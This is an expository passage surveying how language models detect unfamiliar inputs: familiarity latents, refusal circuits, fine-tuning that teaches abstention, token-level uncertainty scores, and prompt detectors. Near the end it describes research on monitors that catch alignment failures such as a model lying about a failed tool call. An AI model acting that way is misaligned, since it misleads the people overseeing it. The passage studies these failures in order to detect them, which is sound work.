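OOD can still be defined for a model trained on nearly everything, although the table might suggest otherwise. A training corpus is a definite collection even when it is secret, and the typos in TinyStories were almost certainly new to the model that Suresh and colleagues trained. Treating OOD as undefined would avoid calling the misconception safe or the disproof suspect, but it would overlook these facts. The difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single obvious reference set.

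OOD is defined only relative to a chosen reference set, so the Hirsch disproof can be in-distribution by its words and out-of-distribution by its argument. This definition makes the term meaningful but doesn't help predict errors. Leaving aside the operator's tasks, none of the reference sets in the table makes the wrong answer look less familiar than the right one.

Others treat OOD as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence from cross-entropy, document counts and typos. The degree still has to be measured from some reference set, so this view supplements the relative one. Error also doesn't always grow in proportion to the shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says that performance can drop abruptly when a language model meets a new language or highly specialised jargon. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had typos, and only 6 more when the share rose to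 75%. A graded score would fail on the two cases in the same way as a yes-or-no score, because any threshold strict enough to reject the misconception as unfamiliar would also reject the disproof.

Familiarity can even cause a wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how an association common in the training data can override the evidence in the question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a similar idea by continuing to train models on sentences about 100 fictional people. With the test questions unchanged, changing only how often the sentences linked each person with an institution changed which of two people the models preferred as an answer. So for a misconception, a high count in the corpus may be a reason for more doubt. The reason to accept the Hirsch disproof came from checking the proof, which works equally well for familiar and unfamiliar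 questions.

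## Familiarity signals inside general-purpose language models

A language model's internal activity may differ between things it has learned about and things it hasn't, even if nobody can describe its training distribution. A designer could use that difference without seeing any training data. Such a signal exists for the names of people, places and works, but it is a better guide to whether the model has learned about the named thing than to whether its answer is right.

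### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

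They then analysed the models' internal vectors with sparse autoencoders. These are small extra networks that approximate a vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

For any input, most of the activations $a_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ with its activation is called a "latent", and many latents each respond to one recognisable thing. To find a latent for unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues took the share of unknown names that activated each latent and subtracted the share of known names that activated it. They calculated this difference separately for the four types of name and ranked latents by the lowest of the four. A latent that fires on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, but on 60% of unknown cities and 20% of known ones, therefore scores at most 40 points.

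The best latents were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. An "unknown" latent fired on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and a "known" latent fired on the real versions. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" latent fired more often and the "known" latent less often.

The labels depend on what a model could recall, not on what its training data contained. If a model has stored facts about a person but cannot retrieve them, as often happened in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, the person's name may be labeled unknown. This definition is more useful for abstention.

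The latents also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to the internal vectors of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

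Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Some heads normally retrieve facts about a name, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to that name. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so chat fine-tuning apparently reused a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

These interventions were large, about twice the length of the vector they changed, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, reading the latents may work better than asking the model. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

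### Refusal as the default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refusal is the starting point and recognition switches it off:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" latents, whatever the question.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" latents, which strengthen the push towards refusal.
3. If the model has learned about that person, "known answer" latents become active and suppress the other two groups.
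4. The model then answers. If nothing suppresses the "can't answer" latents, it declines.

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, it replies with an apology and a statement that it has no record of such a person. Without the conversation format, it completes a sentence about Batkin with a guess, "pickleball", so its default of declining to answer appears to come from fine-tuning.

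Activating the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes makes the model produce words that suggest doubt. But activating the "unknown name" latents alone doesn't make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the successful interventions were much stronger than the latents' normal activity. These latents probably only partly determine whether the model answers.

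This kind of default is attractive for abstention because the model refuses when it doesn't recognise a name, instead of being forced to choose an answer.

### A known name with a missing fact

This design can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image classification paper by other people. It declined to answer the same question about a less prominent researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" latents, which inhibited the refusal. Suppressing these latents strongly enough made the model decline.

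Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It recognises the name in 800 of them and would answer 85% of those correctly, but only 10% of the other 200. If it declines to answer whenever it doesn't recognise the name, it avoids 180 wrong answers but also loses 20 right ones, and the error rate among the questions it answers falls from 30% to 15%. Name recognition cannot separate the remaining 120 errors from the 680 right answers, because they all involve familiar names. It would not prevent the Great Wall misconception either, since both the wall and the Moon are familiar.

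Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a more direct sign of error. They took questions that an older chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered rather than refused, and searched for latents whose activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best latent separated them with an AUROC of 73.2%, which is useful but far from sufficient. The result excludes questions about basketball players because the model refused almost all of them. The latent also responds to ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

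### Training the response to unfamiliar questions

A model can have a familiarity signal and still guess, if its fine-tuning taught it to. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning affects familiar and unfamiliar examples differently. If the base model already associates a question with its answer, fine-tuning can build on that association. Otherwise the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn a single "blind guess" that suits all the unfamiliar examples:

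$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. This guess depends only on the examples in $U$, whereas classifiers without pretraining revert to a constant guess that reflects their whole training set.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with trivia questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and used the number of wrong ones as a measure of unfamiliarity. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so a detector that looked for a new source would have had nothing to find. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model:

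| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | "I don't know" about equally often throughout |

The third version, a control, was trained on as many refusals as the second but did not learn when to refuse, so this learning depends on which questions are paired with refusals. The second version's success is also evidence that the model has a usable internal signal of unfamiliarity. Nothing marked the new questions as unfamiliar, so the model must have relied on some difference in how it processed them.

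The blind guess can be arbitrary. In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the right answers to all unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions then moved towards 50% B and 50% C.

With reinforcement learning, the rewards determine how the model responds to unfamiliar questions, much as they did for the classifiers that could abstain. On four-option questions, a right answer received a reward of 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess averaged −1.75. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and increasingly abstained when it was 0.

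A developer who wants a model to abstain should find out which questions that model can answer correctly before writing its training answers. If experts supply the correct answer to every question, however obscure, the model learns to produce answers that look like an expert's. Labels made for one base model may also be wrong for the next, which will be able to answer different questions.

Long answers are harder because a biography may mix familiar facts with unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and found that the results depend on which model wrote the answers it was trained on. In answers from GPT-3.5, true facts that the reward model can't check get high scores, so it learns to reward unfamiliar claims. In answers from Llama 2 7B, the model being tuned, unfamiliar claims mostly get low scores because they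 are usually wrong. With the reward model trained on Llama's answers, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with the one trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

Each of these models had one narrow task, and the theory describes wholly unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues note that many real questions are partly familiar, as Karpathy's papers were to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The measure of unfamiliarity also counts wrong answers regardless of their cause, so a misconception that the base model repeats 12 times out of 12 gets the same score as a name it has never seen. These experiments do not show whether the model could learn to abstain on both.

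### Detection scores for each token

A language model chooses its next token much as a classifier chooses a class, with one weight vector $w_c$ in its last layer for each token $c$. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, therefore adapt two scores from image classifiers. Let $z$ be the features, $\mu$ the mean of the training features and $\hat{c}$ the leading token. For a model whose last layer adds no constants, the scores are

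$$s_1 = \frac{w_{\hat c} \cdot (z - \mu)}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} \frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)\cdot z}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert \, \lVert z - \mu \rVert}.$$

The first score measures how closely the features align with the weight vector of the highest-scoring token. The second measures how far the features would have to move for another token to score highest, averaged over the $k$ closest alternatives. The detector averages either score over all tokens in an answer, and a low average suggests that the answer is wrong.

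The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Score | Common sense | School mathematics | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.0% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Closeness to output weights | 66.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Distance to decision boundary | 69.2% | 76.4% | 76.2% |

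Closeness to the weights and distance to the boundary both outperform perplexity, but on the common-sense questions closeness to the weights is no real improvement on maximum softmax probability. On a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, distance to the boundary reached 65.7% on those questions, compared with 59.4% for the best of three probability-based baselines. Neither score adds much computing time.

These scores probably do not measure distance from the training data. Because $\mu$ is hard to compute over trillions of tokens, Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. For Llama 3.2 3B, that point is the origin. The first score then reduces to the largest logit divided by the length of the feature vector, and the second to the logit gaps divided by that length and by the distance between the weight vectors. Neither formula uses training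 examples, so the training data affects the scores only through the model's learned weights.

When Liu and colleagues used a mean computed from the benchmark's own training questions instead of the origin, AUROC fell from 66.1% to 62.8%, slightly below perplexity. (That mean described one small dataset, so this is not a test of the real training mean.)

The scores don't depend on the length of the feature vector. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). With features of (4, 3), the leading token has a probability of 73%, and the two scores are 0.80 and 0.14. Features of (40, 30) raise the probability to 99.995% but leave both scores unchanged. The scores therefore avoid the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues found far from the training data, but they also can't be used to detect that the features are ten times longer.

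These signals measure uncertainty about the next token, and Liu and colleagues describe both OOD detection and the detection of false answers as problems of measuring uncertainty. That is not a flaw in a tool for catching errors, but the tool's success is not evidence that the errors came from unfamiliar inputs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, closeness to the weights had an AUROC of 68.2%, compared with 63.8% for perplexity. Apparently, models are somewhat uncertain about some misconceptions even though the subjects are familiar. The advantage over perplexity can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long and there are few values to average.

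### Choosing what counts as familiar

A designer can also choose a reference set instead of trying to recover the one from training. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) collects about 40,000 acceptable prompts from three public instruction datasets and builds a detector, T3, that flags anything unlike them. T3 uses three separate text encoders, rather than the assistant's internals, to turn each prompt into vectors. It then draws a ball around each acceptable prompt that reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour. For a new prompt, it checks whether any balls contain it and how many, and computes two related measures. It then uses a model fitted only to acceptable prompts to test whether the combination is unusual.

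Ganguly and colleagues report the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. They call this FPR@95, but it differs from the FPR95 defined earlier because harmful prompts are the positives here. The table shows the better of T3's two versions and the best competing tool on each test.

| Test set | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive social media posts (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
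| Hateful and offensive tweets (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Harmless prompts on sensitive topics (OR-Bench) | 22.2% | 14.8% |

The lowest rates probably make T3 look better than it is, because in these comparisons the safe examples came from held-out parts of T3's own reference collection, while the harmful ones came from elsewhere. Instructions and tweets differ in form as well as content, so a detector that only recognised tweets would do very well on the first two rows but would also reject harmless tweets. OR-Bench is closer to the difficult cases a deployed system would meet because its safe prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, and T3 flags more than a fifth of those safe prompts.

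The choice of reference set also limits what T3 can detect. When Ganguly and colleagues used a collection of supposedly safe responses that contained a good deal of toxic text, neither T3 nor any other method they tried did better than chance. With the carefully chosen set, T3 detected harmful requests disguised as students' questions with an AUROC of 98%. But a model can still answer a typical prompt incorrectly.

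In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combine a safety classifier with OOD detectors that use a chosen reference set. They trained both the classifier and the detectors on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a failed tool call. Adding the detectors raised the share of these failures the system caught from 39% to 45%, which improved detection more than using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters did. Their benchmark also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often a detector flags something merely because it is unusual.

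*PROOD* (Tint, 2025), by contrast, starts from a description of what to reject. It gives a language model a label such as "impossible to answer" and has it write 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't. The assistant answers all of them, and the detector fits one Gaussian to the vectors of each group's prompt-answer pairs. It scores a new pair by the ratio of the two densities. This has the same form as the best detector's ratio of OOD to ID density, but with invented examples in place of the unknown OOD inputs.

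Including the answer helps when the prompt alone is ambiguous. A question about how to "kill a child" may concern an operating system's processes, and the answer will usually make this clear. On questions that require tools the model lacks, such as a request for the current weather, PROOD reached an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 96.2% for an earlier method that uses only the prompt. Part of this result may come from answers that already include a disclaimer about having no access to live data. A harder test would keep only the questions that the assistant answered with an invented forecast.
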